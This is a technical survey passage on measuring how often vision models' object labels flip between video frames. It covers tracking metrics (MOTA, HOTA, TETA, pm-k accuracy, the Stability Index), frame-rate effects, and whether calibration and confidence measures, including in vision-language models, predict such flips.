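They also describe what happens when the detector mistakes a car for a bus. The "bus" detection cannot join the car's track, so the tracker starts a tentative new track and estimates the car's position from its earlier movement. If the "bus" label lasts for a set number of frames, the tentative track becomes a confirmed object. The tracker deletes a confirmed object after a set number of frames without a detection.

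Suppose a tracker of this kind is following the bicycle at the kerb. It confirms a new object after three consecutive frames with a detection, then keeps it for up to five frames without one.

| Frame | Detector's label | Bicycle track | Vehicle track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bicycle | Detected | None |
| 2 | bicycle | Detected | None |
| 3 | vehicle | Position estimated | Tentative |
| 4 | bicycle | Detected | Deleted |
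| 5 | bicycle | Detected | None |
| 6 | vehicle | Position estimated | Tentative |
| 7 | vehicle | Position estimated | Tentative |
| 8 | vehicle | Position estimated | Confirmed |
| 9 | bicycle | Detected | Position estimated |
| 10 | bicycle | Detected | Position estimated |

A tracker that ignores labels would put all ten detections in one track, and the tester would count four flips, at frames 3, 4, 6 and 9. The tracker in the table puts only "bicycle" detections in the bicycle track and only "vehicle" detections in each vehicle track, so the tester would count no flips within any track. But from frame 8, the planner receives two objects in the same place.

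A tester with only this tracker's output can still recover many of the flips by looking for a new track that starts where another track has just lost its detection. The two tracks probably belong to one object if their boxes overlap heavily and they never both have a detection in the same frame.

Cittadini and colleagues suggest raising the detector's confidence threshold so that fewer unreliable detections reach the tracker. This may improve tracking, but it can make the flip count misleading because frames with unsettled labels may drop out of it. *COVTrack++* (2026), a tracker for very large lists of categories, instead recovers low-confidence detections by comparing them with objects it is already following. It does this because detectors often lose an object between frames that look alike. A flip test should record how many frames lack a detection and use the same threshold for every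 model.

### Three measures for a track

Let ŷₒₜ be the label of object o in frame t, and let Dₒ be the time in minutes from the object's first detection to its last. The simplest measure is the number of flips for each minute that the system follows an object:

flips per object-minute = Σₒ Σₜ 1[ŷₒₜ ≠ ŷₒ,ₜ₋₁] / Σₒ Dₒ

The minority share is the share of an object's frames in which it has any label other than its most common one. If an object has T labelled frames and label a appears in nₐ of them, then:

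minority share = 1 − (maxₐ nₐ) / T

The longest stable run is the longest stretch of consecutive frames in which an object keeps the same label, preferably converted to seconds. It matters most for a system that discards an object's history whenever its label changes, as Uber's did in Tempe.

In the ten-frame example, the minority share is 40%. The longest stable run is three frames, all with the wrong label. At ten frames per second, the four flips happen within 0.9 seconds, or 267 flips per object-minute. A rate from such a short clip is very unreliable, so a tester should add up the flips and the time over many objects.

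The three measures can rank the same tracks differently. Here B stands for "bicycle" and V for "vehicle".

| Labels in ten frames | Flips | Minority share | Longest stable run |
|---|---|---|---|
| B B B B B V V V V V | 1 | 50% | 5 frames |
| B V B V B V B V B V | 9 | 50% | 1 frame |
| B B B B V B B B B B | 2 | 10% | 5 frames |

If the object is a bicycle throughout, the first track's label is wrong half the time, even though that track has the fewest flips. The last track has twice as many flips, but its label is wrong in only one frame.

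An average flip rate can also hide frequent flips in the objects that matter most. Suppose a car's camera films 100 parked vehicles for a minute each without a flip, and one pedestrian for five seconds with five flips. The overall rate is 0.05 flips per object-minute, but the pedestrian's rate is 60. The tester should therefore report rates by category and distance, and give the share of objects with at least one flip.

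The tester also needs a rule for missing detections. If an object is labeled "bicycle", then goes undetected, then is labeled "vehicle", the tester could compare the two labels across the gap or start a new sequence. Comparing across short gaps is usually better, because otherwise a detector that loses an object whenever its label changes would appear perfectly stable. The report should state the longest gap allowed.

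### The worst frame nearby

A different approach is to ask whether a model labels an object correctly throughout a short stretch of video. In their worst-frame test, Shankar and colleagues chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos, called the anchor, and up to ten frames on either side that reviewers had judged similar. They call the score on the worst of these frames pm-k accuracy, where pm stands for "plus or minus" and k is the number of frames:

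pm-k accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max 1[f(b) ≠ yᵢ], taking the maximum over all frames b near anchor i

Here N is the number of anchors, f(b) is the model's label for frame b, and yᵢ is the correct label. If the model gets any of the nearby frames wrong, the maximum is 1 and the whole group fails.

In 2019, Shankar and colleagues tested 45 image classifiers this way. Accuracy on the worst frame was typically 16 percentage points lower than on the anchor in one video collection and 10 points lower in the other. Training on video did not reliably solve the problem. For ResNet50, it raised anchor accuracy in the first collection from 67.5% to 80.8%, but the drop stayed at about 15 points. These networks are old, so the figures are a historical baseline rather than an estimate for current models.

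The drop in accuracy also gives a minimum for the share of objects whose labels flip. If accuracy drops by 15 points, the model must have labelled at least 15% of objects correctly in the anchor frame and wrongly in a nearby frame. The true share may be higher, because pm-k accuracy, like worst-case accuracy under shifts, doesn't count flips between two wrong labels.

Testing the worst frame is much stricter than averaging over nearby frames. Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the best classifiers lost only about 3% of their accuracy on frames up to 0.3 seconds away. They attribute the smaller loss mainly to that study's less strict measure. Reviewing the frames also reduced the measured drop for their best classifier on the first collection from 16.2 to 14.6 points.

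Three detectors also lost 12.5 to 15.7 points of average precision on the worst frames. They still lost 10.6 to 12.4 points when only their boxes were scored and labels were ignored. Misplaced and missing boxes therefore caused much of the drop, so a lower pm-k score for a detector is poor evidence of label flips.

### Why common tracking scores hide flips

Developers usually compare trackers with scores that have no separate term for the label. *NetTrack* (2024) gives the formula for one of the oldest, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA):

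MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + identity switches) / annotated objects

An identity switch is a change in the identity the tracker gives an object, not in the object's label. *HOTA* (2020) introduced a newer score that gives equal weight to finding objects and to linking their detections, but it also leaves out the label.

If developers apply these scores to all objects together, flips have no effect. More often, they calculate a separate score for each category. In the ten-frame example, the bicycle category would then have four missed objects and a MOTA of 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. A detector that lost the bicycle for four frames would get the same bicycle score. The four "vehicle" labels would count as false detections in the vehicle category, mixed in with detections of things that do not exist.

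This method can also give misleading comparisons between trackers. In an example from Li, Danelljan and colleagues, one tracker followed an object perfectly but gave it a slightly wrong label, and scored 0 on both MOTA and HOTA. Another gave the right label but never linked the detections, and scored 33 on MOTA and 44 on HOTA.

Their alternative, track every thing accuracy (TETA), groups detections by location instead of label. It considers only detections that overlap an annotated box by a chosen amount, then calculates three scores:

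- Localisation (LocA) = correct boxes / (correct boxes + false boxes + missed boxes)
- Association (AssocA) = the average, over all correct boxes, of correct links / (correct links + false links + missed links)
- Classification (ClsA) = correct labels / (correct labels + false labels + missed labels), calculated for each category using only well-placed boxes

When the annotations are complete, the classification score also penalises labels on boxes far from any real object. TETA is the average of the three scores. If a tracker links all ten detections of the bicycle and places every box correctly, its localisation and association scores are both 1, and its classification score for bicycles is 0.6, so the tester can see that the errors are in the labels.

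On TAO, separate scores for localisation and classification showed that QDTrack, a widely used tracker, found rare objects as well as common ones but almost never named them correctly. A single score would have hidden this. QDTrack scored 52.4 for localisation on the most frequent categories and 52.7 on the rarest, while its classification score dropped from 24.5 to 0.0.

TETA also makes it harder to gain points by giving one object several labels. When Li and colleagues copied existing tracks and gave the copies other possible labels, TAO's standard score for one video rose from 0 to 62.9. The TETA score fell from 47.6 to 13.8 because the copies counted as false boxes.

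However, TETA does not count flips. A track with six correct labels followed by four wrong ones gets the same classification score as the track that flipped four times. TETA also needs a rule for labels that are correct but less specific. *OCTrack* (2024), a benchmark for trackers with no fixed list of categories, replaces the classification score with one that accounts for several levels of detail.

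### The Stability Index

Wang and colleagues designed the Stability Index to measure whether a detector's output stays steady between consecutive frames. They link each object's detections by its annotated identity and remove the object's real movement, so that a moving car does not count as an unstable one. They then calculate:

SI = SI_c × (SI_l + SI_e + SI_h) / 3

The terms in brackets measure how steady the box is in location, size (extent) and heading. To calculate each one, they make the two boxes identical in every other respect and measure their overlap. A change of 45 degrees or more in heading scores zero. The term SI_c measures the stability of the confidence:

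SI_c = max(0, 1 − |c₁ − c₂| / (c₀.₉₉ − c₀.₀₁))

Here c₁ and c₂ are the confidences in the two frames. The denominator is the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the detector's confidence scores. Without it, dividing all of a detector's scores by ten could make the detector look more stable.

The index describes a detection by its confidence and box, but not its label. Suppose the detector draws the bicycle's box in exactly the right place each time, with a confidence of 0.48, but alternates between the labels "bicycle" and "vehicle". If the matching step accepts either label, the index will be a perfect 1. If the matching step rejects "vehicle" boxes, the flips will look like missing detections.

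A team can therefore improve this index without making its labels steadier. Wang and colleagues trained one detector to make consistent errors on the same object at different times, which raised its index for vehicles from 80.52 to 86.00 out of 100. The increase is good evidence of steadier boxes and confidence scores, but a team would still need to count label flips separately.

### Labels at fixed places

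Some models label every pixel instead of drawing boxes, so a tester can compare the labels at the same position in successive frames. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (Jamwal, 2026) reports this comparison for drone footage. In 20 frames of one scene, between 15.73% and 29.47% of pixels changed label from one sampled frame to the next.

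The top of that range comes from a model that outlines objects without naming them, combined with a simple rule that assigned labels by area. The figures for the two models that produce labels themselves were 15.73% (SegEarth-OV) and 25.39% (SegFormer).

Many of these changes could be correct, because the drone was moving and the same pixel might show a roof in one frame and a road in the next. To account for this movement, Jamwal used the camera's position and the distance to each point to find the pixel that showed the same place in the next frame. Across five scenes, this lowered SegEarth-OV's average from 30.25% to 26.24%. Camera movement therefore explained only about an eighth of the changes, although errors in the measured distances and positions could have caused some of the rest.

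Jamwal then divided the scene into 20-centimetre cubes and collected the labels that SegEarth-OV gave each cube over time. A cube's agreement is the share of its label evidence that supports the most common label, or 1 minus the minority share. This analysis used three labels: building, road and vegetation.

| Frames in which the cube appeared | Share of cubes | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.9% | 1.000 |
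| 2 | 20.3% | 0.873 |
| 3 to 5 | 18.0% | 0.869 |
| More than 5 | 3.8% | 0.869 |

More than half the cubes appeared in only one frame, so their agreement was automatically perfect. Including them makes the model look far more stable than it was. Even an average of 0.873 sounds more reassuring than it should, because a cube that appears in two frames with different labels still has an agreement of 0.5. If each cube had one label per frame, that average would mean that about a quarter of the pairs disagreed.

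Poor measurements can also make a model look more stable. When Jamwal added random errors of 0.3% to the distances, average agreement over all cubes rose from 0.957 to 0.978, although the labels had not improved. The errors had scattered observations of the same place across different cubes, leaving fewer repeated observations in which labels could disagree. A tester should therefore report agreement only for places or objects seen several times, along with how many there were.

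Which model looked more stable depended on the measure. SegFormer's labels changed more often than SegEarth-OV's in the pixel test, but SegFormer had higher agreement in cubes seen at least three times (0.941 against 0.869). The cube comparison discarded every label outside the list of three, which removed about 32% of SegFormer's samples and 2% of SegEarth-OV's. The discarded samples may have included some of SegFormer's least stable labels.

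Jamwal also measured how far the running average of a cube's labels moved with each new frame. It moved less and less because each new frame has less effect on a longer average. Shuffling the frames into a random order produced almost the same average movement, so the shrinking movement doesn't show that the label was settling. Comparing each frame directly with the one before it is a better test.

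For moving objects such as cars and pedestrians, the tester has to follow the object itself instead of a fixed cube. A cube above a road may contain a car in one frame and nothing in the next, so its label ought to change.

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) evaluates generated driving videos by running SegFormer on them and measuring how smoothly the pixel labels change. SegFormer's labels also flicker on real footage, so a low score does not prove that the generated video is flawed.

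### Changes in an impossible order

In some videos, the correct labels follow a known order, so a tester can also find errors by checking the order of the model's labels. For example, surgeons sometimes enter the abdomen with an optical trocar, a hollow instrument with a camera inside that shows each layer of tissue as the instrument passes through it. The camera shows fat under the skin first, then muscle, then the membrane around the abdominal cavity (the peritoneum). If a model labels the layers as muscle, then fat under the skin, then muscle again, it has probably made a mistake.

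Athreya, Melehy and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry*, tested models on 71 such recordings. They divided the circular view into 28 sectors and labeled each sector as one of nine tissues. They counted label changes per sector-minute, which is flips per object-minute with sectors in place of objects. They also calculated the backward share, the share of changes that went to a shallower tissue.

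| Source of the labels | Changes per sector-minute | Backward share | Missed arrivals at the peritoneum or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that judges each frame alone | 66.2 | 47.7% | 1.2% |
| Full method, which also uses neighbouring sectors and frames | 19.5 | 38.2% | 5.4% |
| Model that never allows a backward change | 6.1 | 0.2% | 15.8% |
| Clinicians | 5.9 | 14.8% | Not applicable |

Flicker would produce a backward share near 50%, because a brief switch to another tissue and back creates one change in each direction. The full method flickered much less than the model that judged each frame alone, but its backward share was still more than twice the clinicians'.

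The clinicians' labels show that a backward change is sometimes possible. Once the camera is inside the abdomen, for example, bowel and fat can alternate in view. The clinicians' rate of 5.9 changes is also a minimum, because they annotated only selected frames and did not count any changes between them.

The model with a strict order came closest to the clinicians' flip rate, but it missed 16% of arrivals at the peritoneum or deeper tissue. A low flip rate can therefore come from a model that is slow to register a real change. The model that labeled each frame independently missed few arrivals but reported 83% of them too early, because a single stray label counted as an arrival.

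Another limitation is that the full method uses frames from up to several seconds later, so it can analyse a recording but could not guide a surgeon during the operation. To predict how a live system will behave, a tester has to give it only the current and earlier frames.

### The effect of frame rate

The number of label flips per minute depends on how many frames the system processes per second. Suppose a model labels a bicycle "vehicle" in a random 10% of frames and "bicycle" in the rest. Two consecutive labels will then differ 18% of the time. That gives an average of 108 flips per minute at ten frames per second and 324 at thirty, although the model is equally unreliable in both cases.

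Other flips depend on something that changes slowly, such as the angle of view. If the label changes twice a minute as the car drives past, it will do so at either frame rate, but the share of frame-to-frame comparisons with a flip will be three times as high at ten frames per second as at thirty. The tester should report flips per minute, flips per comparison, and the frame rate.

Skipping frames can also change the result by chance. In the ten-frame example, a system that processes only the odd-numbered frames outputs bicycle, vehicle, bicycle, vehicle, bicycle, which has four flips. One that processes only the even-numbered frames outputs bicycle, bicycle, vehicle, vehicle, bicycle, which has two. A test should use the deployed system's frame rate and, if that system skips frames, try each possible starting frame.

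Athreya and colleagues ran their models on every tenth frame of the surgical videos, plus the annotated frames. This gave about six labels per second for most recordings, but three per second for nine recordings with a lower frame rate. Those nine therefore had about half as many opportunities for a flip each minute.

For pm-k accuracy, the tester should define the window in seconds. The videos in one of Shankar and colleagues' collections ranged from 9 to 59 frames per second, so ten frames could cover from 0.17 to 1.1 seconds. Shankar and colleagues found more errors in frames further from the anchor, so a longer window makes the test harder.

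A low frame rate also makes objects harder to follow, because they move further between frames. Qin, Wang and colleagues found in *Towards Generalizable Multi-Object Tracking* (2024) that this made movement an unreliable guide in one driving dataset, where trackers did better by relying more on appearance. To check whether tracking errors have affected the flip count, a tester can match objects in the video at its full frame rate, then keep only the frames that the deployed system would process.

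### Separating real changes from errors

If the correct label changes during a video, the tester needs to know when. Annotators can mark the period in which each label is correct, such as "bicycle" until a person mounts and "cyclist" afterwards. Every flip within a period is an error. At the boundary, the tester expects one change and measures the delay. If the person mounts at frame 100 and the label changes at frame 112, the delay is 0.4 seconds at thirty frames per second.

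Annotators often label only some of the frames, so the exact moment of a change is unknown. Athreya and colleagues therefore used the interval between the last annotated frame before the change and the first one after it. They counted no error if a model's label changed within that interval, and otherwise measured the distance to the nearer end. Half of their intervals were longer than 4.3 seconds, which would be far too imprecise for a self-driving car.

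Without annotations, a tester can still find some errors by listing which label changes are physically possible, such as a bicycle becoming a cyclist, and flagging those that are not, such as a truck becoming a pedestrian. An animal's species never changes, so if the tracker has followed the right animal, every flip between species means at least one label is wrong. *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference* (2026) describes an animal whose label varied between horse and three kinds of deer. Smoothing the labels over its track removed much of this flicker.

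If a label changes and then reverts within a tenth of a second, the temporary label is probably wrong, because few objects change and change back so quickly. A new label that persists is harder to interpret, because the object may have changed or the model may be repeating an error.

People should then review a sample of the remaining flips. Shankar and colleagues showed reviewers one pair of frames at a time, because viewers often miss large changes when watching a whole video. For each flip, the reviewer can decide whether the object changed, the tracker switched to another object, something blocked the view, or the model changed its label without good reason.

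The review results can be used to correct the overall flip rate. Suppose a tester counts 400 flips in 100 object-minutes, or 4 per minute, and reviewers examine 100 of them, each from a different object chosen at random. They find 15 real changes, 25 tracking errors and 60 errors by the model. If the sampled objects are typical, the model's own rate is about 60% of 4, or 2.4 flips per object-minute, plus or minus roughly 0.4. Objects with many flips may have a different mix of causes, so the tester should review some of those separately.

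## Checking whether confidence gives warning

Flip rates describe a whole test collection, but a running system has to decide whether to trust each individual label. The model's confidence could serve as a warning that needs no extra computation, because it comes with every label. It is useful only if labels that are about to flip have lower confidence than labels that will hold. Most published work instead checks whether confidence matches accuracy, and a model can do well on that check even if its labels flip often.

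### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the standard measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy. The tester sorts a model's labels into bins by confidence, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more labels:

ECE = Σᵢ (nᵢ / N) |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here N is the total number of labels, nᵢ is the number in bin i, aᵢ is the share of those that are correct, and cᵢ is their average confidence. The table shows a made-up test with 200 labels.

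| Confidence | Labels | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 60 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.06. The model is overconfident in every bin, by six percentage points on average.

Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists seven drawbacks of ECE. One is that a model can get a perfect score without using the image. If 60% of objects are vehicles, a model that labels everything "vehicle" with confidence 0.6 has an ECE of zero. The measured value also tends to fall as the test set grows, so a fair comparison needs test sets of the same size. The usual version covers only the winning label, although whether "pedestrian" came second with a probability of 0.4 or 0.04 may matter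 a great deal for planning.

### Why calibrated labels can still flip

Suppose two models each label 100 objects in 100 frames, always with confidence 0.55. The first labels every object correctly in 55 frames and wrongly in the other 45. The second labels 55 objects correctly in every frame and gives each of the other 45 the same wrong label in every frame. Each model is right in 5,500 of 10,000 cases, so both are perfectly calibrated, but the second model's labels never change. If the first model's errors fall at random and always produce the same wrong label for a given object, that object's label changes between consecutive frames 49.5% of the time (2 × 0.55 × 0.45).

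In real networks, too, calibration error can differ widely even when flip rates are similar. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested image classifiers with six mild perturbations, including a two-degree rotation and JPEG compression. ResNet-18 had a flip rate of 8.8% on small photographs of animals and vehicles and 8.7% on retinal scans, but its ECE was 0.009 on the photographs and 0.115 on the scans. The rotation left the tiny retinal images unchanged, so their flip rate for the other five perturbations was about 10%. Across 16 combinations of network and image collection, Kalita and Singh found no significant relation between ECE and a score that combined steady labels with steady confidence.

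Another definition of calibration does take flips into account. In *Consistency Calibration*, Tao, Guo and colleagues (2024) propose that a model's confidence in a label should equal the share of slightly altered copies of an input that receive that label. Lane points out that a tester could measure error this way by substituting that share for the correct answer in existing formulas. If the 100 frames serve as the altered copies, the average gap between confidence and share is 0.045 for the first model above and 0.45 for the second, whose labels are far steadier than its confidence suggests. Like other consistency tests, this measure gives a perfect score to a model that is fully confident and consistently wrong, so it cannot replace ECE.

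### Testing whether confidence predicts flips

The test needs only the results of a perturbation test, with all the scores saved. For each object, the tester takes the confidence and margin from the original image, since a running system would have nothing else to go on before a flip. In video, they come from the frame before each possible flip. The tester then groups the objects by confidence, plots the flip rate for each group, and does the same for the margin. A hypothetical result for 1,000 objects might look like this, with the affected share in place of the flip rate:

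| Margin on the original image | Objects | Objects that flip at least once | Affected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 300 | 30 | 10% |
| Above 0.5 | 600 | 12 | 2% |

Testers summarise the ranking in one number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen object that flips has a lower margin than a randomly chosen object that doesn't, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the margin ranks objects no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them all correctly. The AUROC for the table is about 0.81 if objects in the same row count as ties.

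The AUROC sounds good, but flagging only objects with margins below 0.1 would miss 42 of the 82 that flip, so the report should include the plot as well. It should also give a confidence interval from resampling whole photographs, because the AUROC could be high by luck if only five objects flip.

Confidence and margin are worth plotting separately because predictions with the same confidence can have different margins. If "bicycle" has a probability of 0.50 and "vehicle" has 0.45, the margin is 0.05. If ten other labels have 0.05 each instead, the confidence is still 0.50 but the margin is 0.45, and a flip is much less likely.

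How large a margin has to be depends on how far the perturbation moves the scores. Before a model produces probabilities, it computes a raw score for each label, called a logit. If "bicycle" leads "vehicle" by 2 in logits, "vehicle" has to gain at least 2 on "bicycle" for the label to flip. Kalita and Singh express this as a condition that every flip must meet:

margin ≤ √2 × ‖Δ‖

Here the margin is the gap in logits, and ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the logits. The factor √2 appears because the smallest ‖Δ‖ that closes a gap comes from lowering one logit as much as the other rises. For example, a gap of 2 closes if the logit for "bicycle" falls by 1 and the logit for "vehicle" rises by 1, so ‖Δ‖ is √2.

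A small change to the image can therefore still flip a confident label if it changes the scores enough, as in the butterfly example from Rosenfeld and colleagues. The size of the pixel change is a poor guide to whether a label will flip. In Kalita and Singh's tests on the small photographs, JPEG compression changed the pixels about half as much as brightening did, yet it flipped 21.7% of labels, compared with 2.8% for brightening. Testers should plot each kind of perturbation separately, because a margin that is safe against a change in brightness may not be safe against compression.

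In the same tests, the rank correlation between the margin and the share of perturbations that left the label unchanged ranged from 0.40 to 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match, so low margins give some warning. The margin added almost nothing beyond confidence, but these classifiers chose among at most ten categories, and the two measures could differ more with a longer list. Another reason to record margins is that they can shrink even where the answer stays the same, as Wani and colleagues found when they added noise to images.

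Confidence can also be higher for less reliable labels. Kalita and Singh altered each pixel of an image by at most 2 of its 255 brightness steps, calculating the changes to fool the classifier. Confidence separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of only 0.37, so the attacked images tended to have higher confidence. A score based on mild perturbations reached 0.83. On clean images, however, confidence was better than such scores at finding wrong labels, and it required no extra runs.

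### Temperature scaling

Engineers often correct overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's logits by one number, the temperature T, before turning them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the logit for label k and pₖ is its probability. Engineers choose the T that makes confidence best match accuracy on a set of labelled images. Suppose the only labels are "bicycle", with a logit of 3, and "vehicle", with a logit of 1. At T = 1, the probability of "bicycle" is 0.88. At T = 2, the logits become 1.5 and 0.5, and the probability falls to 0.73.

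Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by the same positive number, which never changes which score is largest, so the labels and the flip rate stay the same. It also does little to make confidence a better warning of errors. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the AUROC for finding errors was 0.876 both before and after scaling. Tao and colleagues give an example of a wrong label whose confidence fell only from 0.997 to 0.903 after scaling.

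Scaling can still change what a complete system does. It may lower a detection's confidence below the threshold, and if a car uses the label from whichever sensor is more confident, scaling one sensor's model can change that label. A language model's temperature setting also divides the logits before the model samples words, so changing the setting can change the answer.

A temperature that suits clear images may also worsen calibration in bad conditions. In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) chose a temperature using clear photographs, on which a small model was right about 99% of the time but less confident than that. The best value was 0.5, which raises confidence. It reduced ECE from 0.090 to 0.002 on clear photographs but increased it from 0.650 to 0.756 on very dark ones, where the model was right only 22% of the time.

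### What detectors add

A classifier gives one label and one confidence for each image, but a detector can draw any number of boxes, including none. When testers compute ECE for a detector, they usually replace accuracy with precision, the share of boxes that match a real object. Lane describes several problems with this substitution.

A detector assigns no confidence to an object it misses, so ordinary ECE leaves that object out. Suppose a detector finds ten objects with confidence 0.9, is right about nine of them, and misses ten others. Its ECE is zero. The expected global calibration error counts each missed object as a false detection with confidence 1. The missed objects are half of the 20 cases and each has a calibration gap of 1, so the error rises to 0.5.

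Detectors also produce many boxes with very low confidence, which can keep the ECE low even when the confident boxes are poorly calibrated. If 900 of 1,000 boxes have confidence 0.02 and a precision of 2%, and the other 100 have confidence 0.9 and a precision of only 60%, the ECE is just 0.03. The average calibration error is 0.15 because it weights both bins equally. Setting a minimum confidence also helps, but the result then depends on the minimum.

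A box can have the right label and still be in the wrong place. With the usual minimum overlap of 0.5, a loose box that meets it counts the same as a perfect one. The localisation-aware calibration error compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average overlap. A detector with a confidence of 0.9, a precision of 0.9 and an average overlap of 0.7 would have a gap of 0.27 (0.9 − 0.9 × 0.7). Lane also cites evidence that detectors are less well calibrated near the edges of an image, where objects first come into a car's view.

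None of these measures counts flips, so a detector needs the flip plot too. The plot may show few flips at low confidence because the weakest boxes fell below the threshold in the perturbed copies. Adding a second curve for the share of objects lost at each confidence level would reveal this.

### Three kinds of confidence in vision-language models

A vision-language model that answers in text offers more than one measure of confidence.

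| Measure | How to get it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read the probability the model gave to each piece of its answer | Some commercial services do not provide it |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a number | It may be almost the same for every image |
| Agreement | Ask the same question several times, with random word choice on, and find the share of answers that match the most common one | It multiplies the computing cost |

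Ferdous compared stated confidence with token probability on 100 photographs of food, each with four possible answers. The test used the original photographs and versions with six kinds of damage, such as blur and glare, at three levels. Qwen2-VL-2B's average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. Under the strongest glare, the model was right 87% of the time, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.91 for token probability.

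The difference was even larger on clear photographs, at 0.49 against 0.92, but the model made only one error there, so those figures are weak evidence. The second model, SmolVLM, seldom gave a usable number. Its token probability was above chance in every condition, though often not by a clear margin.

In the darkest images, accuracy fell to 22% for Qwen2-VL-2B and 42% for SmolVLM, while token probability barely changed and did not clearly predict errors better than chance. A system that works at night therefore needs a separate check on image quality.

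Token probability also becomes less useful when a model reasons in writing before it answers. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this with four sets of questions, including one on breeds of cats and dogs. Token probability was often the best measure for ranking right answers above wrong ones when models answered without reasoning, but the ranking got worse when they reasoned first, even where accuracy improved. They suggest that once a model has written "so this must be a vehicle", the word "vehicle" becomes very likely as its final answer, whether or not it is correct. Agreement among ten answers remained reliable with reasoning.

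Agreement between answers does not always give better warning than stated confidence. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence did better in language models that reason. On mathematics questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.713 with one answer and 0.814 when averaged over several of eight answers, while agreement between two answers reached only 0.705. These tests did not involve naming objects in images, so a team should compare the measures on its own model and images.

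All these comparisons test how well a measure predicts wrong answers, not flips. Agreement between repeated answers is especially easy to misread, because asking about an unchanged image ten times measures only the randomness in the model's word choice. A model may call an object a bicycle all ten times and still call it a vehicle after the image shifts by two pixels. To find out whether a measure predicts flips, a tester has to take it on the original image and then check whether the label changes when the image does.

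### Training models to state their confidence

Training can make stated confidence much more informative. *VL-Calibration* (Xiao, Xu and Gan, 2026) trained models to describe the image, reason about it, and give a separate confidence score for each step. The overall confidence is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is closer to the lower score than an ordinary average would be. For example, scores of 0.3 for the description and 0.9 for the reasoning give 0.45 instead of 0.6.

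They trained the model with reinforcement learning on 12,000 problems, rewarding correct answers and confidence that matched correctness. They had no correct descriptions to compare with the model's own, so they estimated how certain the model should be about what it saw by combining two measures. The first was how much the probabilities of the words in the description changed when they hid 80% of the image. A large change suggested that the model was using the image. The second was how sure the model was of each word.

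Across 13 sets of questions, mostly on mathematics and reasoning, the results were:

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.421 | 0.098 | 0.524 | 0.763 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.401 | 0.071 | 0.553 | 0.764 |

Accuracy also rose, from 51.6% to 72.7% for the smaller model. Since that model had been overconfident, this would have reduced its ECE even if its confidence had stayed the same. The increase in AUROC and the results of an image-removal test are better evidence that confidence became more informative. Xiao and colleagues removed the images from questions that needed them, which lowered the smaller model's average confidence from 0.926 to 0.698 before training and from 0.834 to 0.218 after training.

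Five months later, Yang, Han and colleagues tested whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it has just written (*The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, 2026). In answers to mathematics questions, they replaced the image description, the reasoning or the final answer with a different version and left the rest unchanged. They then compared the probabilities the model gave to each confidence score from 0 to 10 before and after each replacement. The table shows how often these probabilities barely changed.

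| Part replaced | Qwen3-VL-4B | The same model after VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | About 40% | 82% to 90% |
| Reasoning | 18% to 23% | 34% to 48% |
| Final answer | 58% to 72% | 78% to 89% |

The written reasoning had some influence on confidence, especially before the calibration training. But as Yang and colleagues hid more of it, confidence fell slightly, then rose again once they had hidden all of it. Expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me recheck", also had little effect. In the original model, confidence moved by no more than 0.02 in 78.5% of these cases, and neither model became consistently less confident.

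These results are compatible with the test in which confidence fell when the image was missing. A model could judge how hard a problem is from the image and question, without using what it has written. That would be enough to separate easy problems from hard ones and achieve a good ECE. This judgement might be much less useful for a bicycle at the kerb, because the difficulty hardly changes between frames, even when the label does.

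### Confidence without the right image

Nam, Fensore and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models*, found that models' stated confidence stayed high while their answers changed. They asked four open models to classify breast scans from two collections. The main collection had 5,106 questions about how suspicious a scan looked and 5,821 about breast density. The models gave an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 for every option (always including "None of the above"), and a short explanation.

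Each question appeared in six forms. One had the original scan, one had an unrelated photograph, one had a blank grey image, and one had no image. The other two kept the scan, but one reworded the question and the other shuffled the options.

Average confidence in the chosen answer generally stayed between 90 and 100. High confidence is reasonable if a model responds to a missing scan with "none of the above", as InternVL3-8B did 91% of the time on the questions about suspicious scans. MedGemma-4B, which had medical training, never chose that option on those questions and instead assigned a category to the missing scans, with an average confidence of about 95.

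Shuffling the options and adding new ones, such as "not assessable", changed between 40% and 99% of answers, depending on the model and question. Order alone may not explain all the changes, since Qwen2-VL-7B, for example, often switched to a new option. Rewording the question changed fewer answers, between 3% and 38%.

These questions were difficult for the models. None did better on suspicious scans than a program that always gave the most common answer, which would have been right 59.4% of the time. Confidence may be more informative on objects that a model recognises well, but a team cannot assume so. Checking this by repeating the test with blank images and shuffled options takes little effort.

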